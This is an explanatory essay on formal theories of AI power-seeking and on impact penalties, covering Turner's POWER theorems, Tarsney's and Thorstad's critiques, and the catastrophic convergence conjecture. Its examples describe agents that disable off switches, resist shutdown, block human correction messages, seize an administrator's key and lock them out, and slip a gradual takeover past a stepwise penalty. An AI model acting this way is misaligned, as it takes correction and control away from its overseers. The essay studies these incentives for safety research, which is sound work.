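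In the three-state factory, the robot can reach any of the three states in one step from the ordinary state and stay there, so the same calculation gives it a POWER of 0.75, the average of the best of three random numbers. Breaking the lathe reduces this to 0.5. Oddly, taking the key also reduces it, to 0.74, because the key opens nothing in this model and leaves the robot one step farther from the broken-lathe state. Taking the key can increase POWER only if the model includes the rooms it opens. If the robot can enter one such room directly from the key-in-hand state and stay there, the ordinary and key-in-hand states have equal POWER. With two or more such rooms, the key-in-hand state has more.

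The advantage is never large, however. Turner and his co-authors prove that when two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards, or 0.1 here. A robot that can fetch the key whenever it likes already has nearly all the power that the key would give it, so by this measure it gained most of that power when the supervisor left the key within reach.

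POWER also depends on which goals go into the average. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only goals that reward being shut down, shutdown has the highest POWER. Because the formula assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, it can also overstate what a real agent can do. For example, some sequence of actions would lead almost anyone to buy a winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore offer a variant that uses the policy an agent would actually come up with for each goal. In this variant, an agent gains power as it learns how its environment works, even if nothing outside it has changed.

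### An ordering instead of a number

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, compares how much power different positions give an agent without giving each one a score. The agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives it a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome, and its position consists of all the lotteries it can choose from. On the simplest ordering, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more. A stricter version requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction, as might happen if the agent had more money or computing power to spend on any goal. Two looser versions allow outcomes to be relabelled before the comparison, so a choice between tea and coffee gives as much power as a choice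 between red and blue.

Many pairs of positions remain unranked on all four. Tarsney proves that this is unavoidable for any ordering meant to predict which position an agent is likelier to choose when its goals are unknown. Suppose there are four outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and face equal chances of the other three. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to a half, leaving the others at a sixth each. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first position, where it is certain to get a good outcome, to the second, where its chance is five in six. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, where its chance of getting it is a half instead of a third.

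This complicates subtracting a penalty for power gain from an agent's reward, because the penalty must have a value for every action, including actions that lead to positions like these. Designers can get that value only by deciding which goals to average over and how much weight to give each, as POWER requires them to do with $\mathcal{D}$.

### Power over other people

All these accounts concern power to achieve things, but fears about AI often concern power over people. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) draws on the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes three kinds of human disempowerment. AI systems might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate them so that they can no longer build flourishing lives, or disenfranchise them so that they no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. An agent could have high POWER without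 doing any of these things.

One agent can gain power to achieve things without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each has complete power over the order, even though the others do too. That changes once they want different toppings and stop deferring, since one person can be sure of getting mushrooms only if nobody else can prevent it. In the robot example, the supervisor loses only some power if the robot copies the key and returns the original. The supervisor can still open every door but can no longer keep the robot out.

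The conflict is sharper when resources are scarce. Thorstad discusses a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which the universe consists of regions and an agent can move resources between them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it takes that region's resources whenever it can use them better elsewhere. If it cares a little, it still takes them once the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose in that region. People who live there lose those resources. Thorstad replies that designers choose how much the agent cares about each region. They could make it care a lot about the region where people live, and it would then move resources towards people.

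An agent's power to achieve things comes at other people's expense when they compete with it for the same resources, or when they want incompatible outcomes and won't give way. Turner and colleagues say they have no formal account of when seeking POWER tends to disempower others. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, cited on this point in Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer agents to interact with. Some later designs avoid relying on a connection between the agent's power and other people's disempowerment by making human power what the AI should increase.

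### Why optimal policies tend to seek power

The theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is less trivial than the claim that agents with goals want power, which could be said to follow from defining power as the ability to achieve goals. The theorem applies to a decision process with finitely many states, which the agent can fully observe, and compares two actions at a fork, such as going left or right at the junction. The main condition is that the futures available on the right contain a copy of those available on the left, meaning that states can be paired so that everything the agent could do on the left has a counterpart on the right.

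Two further conditions concern the paths between states. For going right to tend to give at least as much POWER, the agent must be unable to return to the fork after going left. For going right to tend to be optimal, the agent must be unable to reach either side except by choosing it at the fork. The junction satisfies all of these, and the argument then takes a few steps:

1. Pair A with C, B with D, and the two entrances with each other. Staying at A corresponds to staying at C, and alternating between A and B corresponds to alternating between C and D. The right room also allows the agent to stay at D, which has no counterpart on the left.
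2. Take any reward function that makes going left strictly better than going right.
3. Swap the rewards within each pair. The right room is now worth at least what the left room was worth before, because the agent can do everything there that it could do on the left. The left room is worth no more than the right room was. Going right is therefore strictly better.
4. Swapping again restores the original rewards, so no two left-favouring reward functions can turn into the same right-favouring one. Each has a partner of its own, and the right-favouring functions must be at least as numerous.

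"Tend" has a special meaning here. Reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way produces a set of versions of that function. Going right tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, at least as many of these versions favour going right as favour going left. The count gives each version equal weight, regardless of how often designers would choose it, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose a good one.

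Exact copies are rare in realistic environments, so the paper also proves a version of its result for agents that care only about their average reward over the long run. That average depends on where the agent ends up. Shutdown is one final state, and if the agent could stay in at least two other places, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. This is the basis for the paper's claim that such agents tend to avoid being switched off.

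Gaining power isn't always optimal, though. In one of the paper's examples, going north gives the agent a POWER of 0.75 and going north-east gives it 0.67. The northern route leads to one more final destination, but it is a detour for most goals and the best choice only a third of the time. The theorem is also relevant to side effects. The paper suggests that most optimal policies would avoid immediately breaking a vase, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. An agent that keeps its options open for its own purposes may therefore be careful with vases and still resist being switched off.

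### Agents that are not optimal

No real agent finds the best policy for every goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever its settings lead to the first set, some rearrangement of those settings leads to the second. The settings can be a reward function or anything else that directs the agent's choices.

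Their example simplifies the video game Pac-Man to three outcomes: a ghost kills the player, or the player survives and gets either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order. Death gets the highest value in two of the six possible orders and survival in four, because two outcomes require the player to stay alive. The general theorem applies to any smaller and larger sets of outcomes. If every setting that favours the smaller set can be rearranged in $n$ ways that favour the larger one, and no two of these rearrangements produce the same setting, then at least $n$ times as many settings favour the larger set.

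In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a small room. Turner and Tadepalli consider an agent that wants to see a particular screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because there are many other rooms and the player could be carrying different items. If outside screens are $n$ times as numerous, at least $n$ times as many reward functions favour leaving as favour staying. In this sense, the tendency to seek power grows with the power at stake.

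The result covers some very simple decision-makers, including one that picks a final outcome at random and one that tries out actions and learns which earns the most reward. It doesn't cover an agent that always does the same thing, or DQN, an early deep-learning system that never learned to leave the first room, because changing its reward couldn't get it to places it couldn't find. Turner and Tadepalli expect better training methods to be more retargetable because they can teach an agent to do more things. On this view, the agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they weren't yet capable of it. The result would be less worrying if the AI's goals matched human interests, or if changing its settings altered only its immediate actions, not the outcomes it aimed for.

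### What the theorems show about real systems

Thorstad thinks the theorems are too weak to support the argument for an AI catastrophe. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument requires that many agents are likely to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own, but the theorems show only that agents tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which links catastrophe to power-seeking, therefore needs a separate argument.

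Thorstad also questions the counting of states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most reward functions favour going there. Either designers can make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that all those states are much the same. Thorstad finds the second answer more plausible, but it undermines the original argument, which relied on shutdown being only one state among many. The objection is a good one, and the factory key had a similar problem, since whether it counted as a power gain depended on how many rooms the model included behind the locked doors.

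Thorstad's other main objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by rearranging its values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit a crime. He expects a superintelligent agent, trained on imperfect but reasonably well-chosen data, to learn that disempowering humanity is worse than being shut down.

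That expectation is harder to defend than the objection. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and he takes this as evidence that language models understand such things. But Turner argues in his thesis that an AI may know exactly what people want and still not do it. In an earlier paper, Thorstad accepts that moral understanding and moral motivation are different, and says that anyone who predicts a severe lack of either must argue for it. The theorems do not provide that argument, because they count possible goals and don't show which goals training produces.

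Turner has also questioned how well his own results apply to trained systems. In a 2022 post that Turner and Tadepalli summarise, he argued that a trained agent does not necessarily seek reward. Reward determines how the agent's neural network changes during training, but the finished network may not pursue reward in new situations. If he is right, a theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions doesn't directly describe such a network. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would still train different internal goals into an agent, so changing the reward could redirect it towards power. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

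Tarsney defends a more limited claim about an agent that maximises expected value and whose goals are random, meaning that every reassignment of values among outcomes is equally likely. He rules out no set of values except complete indifference. Such an agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful of two positions, as ranked by his simplest ordering. On his stricter ordering, it is almost certain to do so, and will also accept some loss or risk to reach the more powerful position. Staying alive usually counts as a gain in power on these orderings, and free information never reduces an agent's power.

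Tarsney is cautious about what his results imply. Real choices nearly always open some possibilities and close others, so these two orderings will seldom rank one choice above another. An agent might also be averse to power-seeking itself, and Tarsney has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. His results are most informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most goals would make such power attractive unless the agent already expected to do very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. He thinks the same reasoning may predict very little in a world with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for such power and trying to get it is dangerous.

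## Cases where the two goals separate or conflict

A robot tidying an office could knock over a vase on its way to the bin, or copy the network administrator's digital key when the administrator leaves a screen unlocked. Both acts are side effects because neither is part of tidying, but copying the key increases the robot's abilities, while knocking over the vase reduces them.

Four auxiliary goals can be used to measure the difference: putting flowers in the vase, sending a message to all staff, booking any meeting room, and changing who can open which door. The table gives the robot's attainable utility for each goal, from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented for illustration.

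| After the robot | Flowers | Message | Rooms | Doors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| breaks the vase | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| copies the key | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

A penalty can compare each action with doing nothing and add up the changes across the four goals. The result depends on which changes the penalty counts.

| Changes counted | Penalty for breaking the vase | Penalty for copying the key |
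|---|---|---|
| Decreases only | 1 | 0 |
| Increases only | 0 | 1.4 |
| All changes | 1 | 1.4 |

If the penalty counts only decreases, the robot avoids the vase but copies the key whenever the key is at all useful. The robot does not copy the key if the penalty counts only increases, but it breaks the vase to save a step.

The average in the first table is close to POWER, which also averages attainable utility over many goals. Breaking the vase lowers the average by 0.25, and copying the key raises it by 0.35. If designers subtracted the net change in this average from the robot's reward, the robot would earn a small bonus for breaking the vase. It could also break the vase to offset the penalty for copying the key, since doing both would bring the average to 0.65, a measured gain of only 0.10. Counting only the increases, goal by goal, prevents this because the increases from copying the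 key total 1.4 whether or not the robot breaks the vase.

The example assumes that the robot will soon lose the chance to copy the key. If the screen stayed unlocked all week, copying the key would hardly change the robot's attainable utilities, just as fetching the master key would hardly change the factory robot's, because it could fetch that key at any time.

Four kinds of conduct are possible if impact means losses and power gain means a rise in what the agent can do.

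| | Little or no power gain | Large power gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Low impact** | An agent corrects a spelling mistake in a report, as its user asked. | An agent copies an administrator's key and leaves every file and account as it was. |
| **High impact** | An agent that needs disk space deletes the only copy of a customer archive. | An agent takes over another department's servers for its own job and wipes the work stored on them. |

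Each restraint gives the agent some reason not to seize the servers, and neither discourages correcting the spelling. The archive and the copied key are the cases that matter for the comparison, because designers who adopted only one restraint would miss one of them.

Experiments have produced something like the copied key. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) tested an agent with a penalty on decreases in five gridworlds. The agent kept a crate out of a corner, avoided bumping into a person, and passed the tests for interference and offsetting. In the fifth gridworld, it disabled its off switch, as did the agents that Krakovna and colleagues penalised only for losses.

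### Is gaining power itself an impact?

One could object that the copied key is in the wrong cell, because an agent that suddenly controls a company's network has made a big difference to the company, even if it has not yet touched a file. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, a forum post, defines impact this way. It counts an act as impactful if it uses up resources that other goals would have needed, or if it improves the agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. On this account, painting some cars pink has a low impact, but filling the universe with pink cars has a high impact because little else is possible afterwards. Improving an algorithm only for the task at hand changes the agent's abilities far less than inventing a powerful algorithm that would help with almost anything.

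The objection is right whenever the measure of impact counts every change in the agent's own abilities. In that case a little arithmetic settles the matter. The change in an average can never be larger than the average size of the changes:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i\right| \le \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the change in attainable utility for goal $i$, and $n$ is the number of goals. For the copied key, both sides are 0.35. For a robot that copies the key and breaks the vase, the left side is 0.10 and the right side is 0.60. Capping the right side therefore also caps the rise in average ability, so no act can combine low impact with a large power gain.

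This guarantee covers only the goals on the list. If all four auxiliary goals had been about flowers, copying the key would not have affected the robot's ability to achieve any of them and would have counted as no impact, although the robot could now lock the staff out of the building. Limiting the total change also limits the gain in power, but a limit on power gain alone would not protect the vase.

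Relative reachability and the future-tasks method with a baseline give the opposite answer, because neither penalises a gain.

When impact is measured by a list of features of the world, the penalty for copying a key depends on what the robot is likely to do next. Copying the key does not affect features such as the air pressure in Dhaka or share prices in Shanghai. If the robot is likely to use the key, some of the predicted features may change, and the penalty will include those changes. If it will probably just hold the key, the penalty is close to zero. Some gains in power affect the features even less, such as when a robot reads a manual and learns how the door system works. Naiff and Goel accept that a more powerful agent could have a greater impact despite a feature-based limit, but they expect added power to weaken this kind of limit less than one based on reachability.

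If impact means a change in what some person can achieve, the impact of copying the key depends on how the robot would use it. If the robot were sure to follow the administrator's instructions, the copied key could increase what the administrator can achieve by letting them delegate more work. The robot's gain in power would then be a welcome impact.

The objection holds under some definitions, but it does not show that limiting impact always limits power, because several of the leading impact measures were designed to ignore the changes that make up a power gain.

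### How keeping options open can mean keeping power

In the cases so far, the two restraints have only missed different risks. They conflict when the method for preventing side effects gives the agent a reason to keep its power or gain more.

The clearest conflict arises when designers reward an agent for being able to do whatever task comes next. Suppose each of the four office goals is equally likely to be the robot's next task. The extra reward is then proportional to the averages in the first table: 0.55 for doing nothing, 0.30 for breaking the vase and 0.90 for copying the key. The same reward therefore discourages the robot from breaking the vase and encourages it to copy the key.

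Krakovna and colleagues work out how strong this incentive is in a world with only two states. The agent starts in state 0. If it does nothing, it moves to state 1 and can never return, but it can act to stay where it is. Its future task will be to reach state 0, with probability $F(0)$, or state 1, with probability $F(1)$. When the current task offers no reward, staying put is worth more than doing nothing if:

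$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1)$$

An agent in state 0 can still move to state 1 later, so staying risks only a short delay, while letting itself move means losing state 0 for good. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, the agent will resist the move unless state 1 is at least ten times as likely as state 0 to be the goal.

Krakovna and colleagues have in mind losses such as food that a person is about to eat. But the states could equally be "running" and "switched off", with people about to switch the agent off. The same agent would then resist unless its future task was at least ten times as likely to require being off as being on. It would resist because being switched off is the most irreversible loss of options it can suffer, not because it values survival for its own sake.

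A baseline removes this incentive in worlds without chance by capping the reward for each task at what the reference agent could earn. In the office, this gives 0.55 for the no-op, 0.30 for breaking the vase and 0.55 for copying the key. The robot no longer earns extra for copying the key, but it also incurs no penalty, so it will still copy the key if doing so would speed up its tidying even slightly.

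An impact penalty can make it harder for an agent to give up power than to gain it. Suppose the robot has copied the key, and the penalty counts only decreases in its abilities from a stepwise baseline, which compares each act with doing nothing at that moment. Copying the key incurred no penalty, and neither does keeping the copy. Deleting the copy would be penalized because it would reduce the robot's abilities by 1.4, assuming it won't get another chance to copy the key. Counting all changes would discourage the robot from copying the key in the first place, but once it had the copy, deleting it would still incur the same penalty.

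An inaction baseline, which is what the robot could do if it had never acted, works better in this case. If the penalty counts all changes, the robot is penalized for the difference for as long as it holds the key, so it has a reason to delete the key. The same kind of offsetting made an agent put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt. The penalty encourages offsetting both when the agent has done something good and when it has taken something it should return, but offsetting is desirable only in the second case.

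Power can also make the limit on side effects less effective. Naiff and Goel observe that a powerful agent can do drastic things and keep its abilities. In the office example, if the administrator's key allows the robot to order supplies, it can break the vase and have a new one delivered. Its attainable utility for arranging flowers might then fall from 1 to 0.95 instead of to 0, so the penalty would be 0.05 instead of 1. If the vase was an heirloom, its owner still loses just as much. An agent that wanted to work fast under a limit on losses would therefore have a reason to acquire the key first.

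### An agent that learns its objective late

These conflicts remain even when careless formulas are replaced with a better account of why side effects matter. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) offers such an account, and it shows the conflict most clearly.

In one proposed game, a human and an AI assistant can both see the state of the world, but only the human knows the true reward function. The assistant knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over possible reward functions. At some random step $t$, the human tells the assistant the true one, and the assistant acts optimally for it from then on. The question is how the assistant should act before then.

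Many people have to prepare at work before they know exactly what they will be asked to do. A taxi driver without a passenger waits where they can quickly reach a range of likely customers, and a restaurant prepares for a range of orders before anyone sits down. Side effects matter for the same reason, since a vase broken now may be needed for a later task.

Turner and his co-authors prove that the assistant's expected score, as an average per step, is:

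$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t}\gamma^i\,\bar{R}(s_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\,\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s_t,\gamma)\right]$$

$\bar{R}$ is the average of the possible reward functions, and $s_i$ is the state at step $i$. The proof splits the assistant's life at the moment when the human speaks:

1. Before that moment, the assistant cannot tell the possible objectives apart, so it can expect only their average reward in each state it visits.
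2. Afterwards, it gets the best achievable result for whichever objective is true. Averaged over the possibilities, this is the average attainable utility of the state it has reached.
3. POWER is the same average with the reward for the current state taken out and the scale adjusted. Moving that one reward into the first sum leaves exactly the formula above.

The quantity in the second term is therefore POWER, calculated for the goals the human might have. The complete score differs from POWER because it also includes the average reward collected along the way, and it counts POWER only at the moment of correction, discounted for the wait.

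These differences disappear if every state has the same average reward, as happens when the designers' uncertainty treats all states alike. The first term is then the same whatever the assistant does, so its best policy is to have as much discounted POWER as possible when the human speaks. As the expected wait approaches infinity, the second term vanishes, and the assistant's best policy is to pursue the average reward.

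The balance between these extremes depends on how soon the assistant expects to hear from the human. Suppose there is a fixed probability $p$ of this at each step. The problem then reduces to an ordinary decision process with the reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s)\right]$$

and the discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$. If the assistant expects to wait ten steps on average, $p$ is 0.1 and its ability to pursue other goals has a ninth of the weight of the average reward. If it expects to wait two steps, the weights are equal. An assistant that expects an early correction thus has more reason to gather options while it waits.

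Turner and colleagues also rewrite the solution so that it resembles an impact penalty. The rewritten version takes the average reward and subtracts a multiple of the difference between what the assistant could have achieved after doing nothing from the start and what it can achieve now. The assistant is penalised if it has lost abilities, but it receives a bonus if it has gained some, because the difference is then negative. Relative reachability would ignore such a gain, and AUP would penalise it. Turner and colleagues do not derive either method as a solution to the game, and they describe the choice between these ways of counting as still more an art than a science. Turner places the game in the part of the thesis about side effects, even though an agent that follows its solution seeks power.

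Turner and his co-authors ran an AUP agent and an ordinary agent in two gridworlds to check whether the game's score captures side effects. In one, the agent could push a crate into a corner on its way to the goal, and in the other, it could bump into a person. They corrected each agent after ten steps and calculated how well it could do from there on 1,000 random objectives. With the crate, the AUP agent scored higher on 78% of them. With the person, it scored higher on 49%, and the median difference was almost zero.

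The researchers were unsure why the results differed. Bumping into the person removes them from the grid, which may leave the agent just as able to pursue most random goals. If so, the score omits the worst part of this side effect, the person's injury, which matters even when it doesn't reduce the agent's options. The AUP agent scored far higher when the true objective did penalise the collision, so the game can account for the harm if the human's possible objectives include it.

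They also tried an agent whose penalty was the net rise in its average attainable utility, which is nearly a penalty on POWER. It acted exactly like the AUP agent before the correction in both gridworlds. This is surprising because such a penalty should reward an agent for losing abilities, as it would reward the office robot for breaking the vase, and because the theory of the game adds average ability to the reward instead of subtracting it. The match shows that these two gridworlds can reveal little about power. To tell the two restraints apart, a test would have to offer the agent something like the key.

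### Whose options does the agent preserve?

The game's formula measures the assistant's POWER. It has no term for what the human could do alone, because the human can speak but can't move anything. This omission is harmless within the game because the assistant adopts the human's objective as soon as it hears it, so the human can then get the assistant to do anything it is able to do. If the office robot were such an assistant, and the administrator were about to choose one of the four goals, the robot should leave the vase intact and copy the key, and both would benefit the administrator.

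The argument holds only if the human's message arrives at a time the assistant cannot affect. A real agent with control of the network might be able to delay or block the message. Turner and his co-authors warn that, to keep pursuing its current objective, an agent that shares an environment with people may prevent them from correcting it. It could also wander too far away for them to reach it easily.

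An agent that had really adopted the game's objective would have no motive to block the message, because it needs the information in the message to score well. The risk comes from an agent that has learned to keep its options open but has a goal of its own. For the first ten minutes in the office, the two agents could behave identically. The 2022 paper acknowledges that a formula for the right motives does not tell anyone how to train an AI to have them, and it describes that problem as most of the work.

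The robot can also reduce the administrator's options while keeping its own, even if no message is blocked. Suppose it copies the key and then changes the password so that only it can use the network. Its own attainable utilities stay at 1, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, so a measure of its lost options would be zero. But the administrator can no longer send a message, book a room or change a lock without asking the robot. This does no harm within the game, because the robot always does as it is told once it knows the objective, but an administrator in an office would have no guarantee of that.

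## The argument that an agent which gains no power causes no catastrophe

If the office robot had lost more reward for each gain in power than the gain was worth, it would not have copied the administrator's key. Turner argues more generally that limiting an agent's power gain is enough to prevent catastrophe, even if the agent's goal is wrong.

The argument starts from a conjecture. Writing as TurnTrout (2020), in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if every policy that is optimal for it, and stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to the future, does what people want. The conjecture is that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." Combined with an ideal penalty on power gain, it leads to the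 following argument:

1. When a misaligned goal leads an agent to cause a catastrophe, the reason is mainly that gaining power would help the agent achieve the goal.
2. An agent that loses more reward by gaining power than the power would earn it has no incentive to seek power.
3. Such an agent therefore has no incentive to cause a catastrophe, and it will not cause one.
4. None of these steps depends on what people value, so the conclusion holds even if nobody has specified human values.

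Turner supports the first premise with two claims. One is that people can get most of what they want as long as they control the future. Human values may be intricate, but with energy, time and skill people can recover from almost any particular loss. They could not if their values were such that a single tied shoelace anywhere in history ruined the universe.

The other claim is that an agent realistically has a reason to take control from people only if control helps it achieve its own goal. Control often would help, because agents compete for the same resources. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Although their reward formulas are identical, each could do more if the other were gone, so they fight. Most agents want something other than power, but they need many of the same resources to get it.

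Turner later gave the conjecture a 70% chance of being true and, if it was true, gave the ideal penalty an 85% chance of preventing catastrophe. Together, these estimates give the whole argument about a 60% chance of holding. He gave only a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

### Why this would settle the problem of measuring impact

Turner wanted a measure of impact that is easy to specify and gives catastrophes a high score and reasonable plans a low one. An ideal measure of power gain would do all of this if the first premise is true. For example, a paperclip-making agent would receive a large penalty for building many factories or copying itself. It would receive only a small penalty for making its existing process slightly more efficient, so it would have a reason to improve the process instead.

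Such a measure would also avoid two questions that arise when measuring change in the world. The first is how to treat distant effects. If an agent rearranged stars that nobody could ever reach, the physical change would be enormous, but the agent's abilities would stay the same and so would its penalty. The second is which effects the agent is responsible for. Turner imagines a maze in which going north somehow causes a tornado in the east and going south causes a volcano to erupt in the west. The agent doesn't have to work out which disaster it caused, because its penalty depends only on what it can do afterwards. This makes the calculation easier, but the penalty would be the same if people lived beside the volcano.

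The agent's picture of the world may also lack the features that designers want it to track. Attainable utility is calculated from reward, which every agent in a decision process already has. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the TurnTrout post, doubted that this makes the concept easy for an agent to use, because people also have a built-in reward system but need a good deal of education to understand it or form goals about it.

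Designers also face the question of description when they choose auxiliary goals. According to one answer in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, a discussion thread that Turner opened in 2019, goals picked at random would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. Almost any movement would then change what the agent could achieve. Designers could limit the agent's senses so that it couldn't detect the molecules, but then it might not detect poisonous gas either. Turner's argument avoids the question only as long as nobody has to calculate power.

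### Catastrophes without a motive to gain power

The conclusion doesn't follow from the conjecture as Turner worded it. Joe Collman's analogy was that people teleported to the moon tend to die because of a lack of oxygen, but we can't conclude that they would tend to live if they had oxygen, since something else there would kill them. Collman suggested using a stronger claim that Turner had made elsewhere, that whenever the optimal policy for a non-malicious goal is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. This version supports the argument because a reward with a penalty subtracted is itself a goal. If the optimal policy for that goal were catastrophic, power-seeking would have to be the reason, but the penalty has removed power-seeking.

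The stronger claim also determines which criticisms matter. Thorstad argues that misalignment comes in degrees and that most of it would be harmless. For example, a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed their loss of power. Thorstad finds nothing this extreme in known training failures, such as an agent that put a bucket over its head so that it would see fewer dry tomato plants. Even if Thorstad is right that catastrophe is unlikely, the argument still holds, because it requires only that power-seeking causes any catastrophes that misaligned goals do produce.

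Accidents challenge the argument more directly. Turner accepts that an AI could mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war without seeking power. The conjecture is about why a catastrophic policy would be optimal for an agent, so it doesn't cover blunders. It doesn't cover malicious goals either, since an agent that valued harming people for its own sake would need no other reason to harm them.

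Rohin Shah defends this narrower aim. He thinks designers should mainly try to prevent an AI from causing a catastrophe intentionally, without trying to guarantee that it makes no accidental mistakes. This is a reasonable way to divide up the work, but people can't always recover from an accident, and the harm a mistake does depends partly on how powerful the agent already is.

An agent can also do harm deliberately without gaining power. One reader described a health assistant whose score is highest when its user is dead, because dead people don't fall ill. Killing the user would maximize its score but give it no power, and it would probably lose power, since someone would switch it off. Turner replied that this would be bad but would not threaten humanity as a whole, which is what he means by a catastrophe here. That reply depends on the assistant having few users. If it advised every household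 in a country about medicines, it might be able to kill a great many people in one morning with the access it already had. A penalty on gaining power would not discourage this, but a penalty on both gains and losses of power might, if the assistant expected people to shut it down afterwards.

### Power the agent already holds

The health assistant is dangerous because of the power its designers gave it. A penalty on power gain compares the agent's abilities with a baseline, so it does little to limit abilities already in the baseline.

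A reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure* asked about an agent that people are about to confine to a box, but that is almost certain it could seize control. Going into the box would greatly reduce its abilities, while seizing control would preserve them, so the reader suspected that the penalty would favour seizing control. Turner answered that the penalty would favour going into the box, because if that would happen when the agent does nothing, it matches the baseline, and any action to prevent it incurs a heavy penalty.

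This answer works when people act in time. If nobody is preparing a box, seizing control may hardly raise the agent's attainable utility, just as the factory robot gained little by taking a key that was always within reach. Turner is not very worried about an agent that has a lot of power but hasn't yet caused a catastrophe, because he thinks the harm comes from a change in who holds power. But an agent's circumstances can change while its power stays the same, and a goal that was harmless may then become harmful.

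An agent that already has power can also cause a catastrophe by doing nothing. Turner's example of a misaligned but harmless goal makes inaction the only optimal policy. A commenter called Pattern pointed out that giving that goal to an asteroid-deflection system could cause a catastrophe. The system would gain no power and, measured against a no-op, would have no impact.

### Gaining power in small steps

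Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to seize control, and its attainable utility is $\gamma^n$ when $n$ steps remain. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, this starts at 0.37 and rises to 1. No step raises it by more than 0.01 compared with a no-op, so a monitor that flagged only large jumps would miss the takeover. A penalty that added up the gains would reach 0.63.

Another reader of *Towards a New Impact Measure* found a way around even a running total if the baseline is stepwise. The agent builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it does nothing for at least one of the next 100 steps. Suppose its plan to take control has 60 steps left. If it continues, it will have 59 steps left plus the one-step delay. If it does nothing for one step, it will still have 60 steps left, with no delay. It is 60 steps from control either way, so the measured gain is zero. The same holds at every step, so the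 agent takes control one step late and is penalized only for building the device.

An inaction baseline would detect this, because it compares the agent with one that never built the device or began the plan, but it would also bring back the incentive for harmful offsetting. The second premise is therefore true of an ideal penalty almost by definition, but a real penalty might remove only the incentive to gain power in ways it measures, leaving the agent with a reason to look for other ways.

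### Drift without any high-impact act

Control might be lost even more gradually, without any agent seeking power. In *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Turner asked why some researchers doubted that work on impact measures would help with the main problems of AI alignment, and listed doubts of his own. One of them, which he credited to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, was that the world might gradually go wrong while every agent stayed within its limits.

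Christiano expects AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated until people can't get anything done without it. Over a few months or years, they then lose the ability to choose where they are going. They don't stop to fix the problem because they don't trust everyone else to stop too. A company that asks an AI to negotiate its contracts or help design its next product wants the AI to affect the world, so nobody in this story asked for a small impact and got a large one by mistake. Christiano therefore asks in what sense the terrible outcomes involve more impact than the behaviour people intended.

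Turner replied that a limit would still help, because each agent could push the world only a small distance in any direction and no single agent's abilities would suddenly surprise people. He wanted a measure under which many agents together would have no more impact than the sum of their separate allowances. He also said he had not yet seen a terrible scenario with a low objective impact, meaning little change in people's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. He may be right about the overall outcome, since people in Christiano's story lose a great deal of power. But no single agent has to gain the power they lose, and a million small allowances can add up to a very large change. The TurnTrout post deliberately excludes such risks and considers only one smart AI acting on the world.

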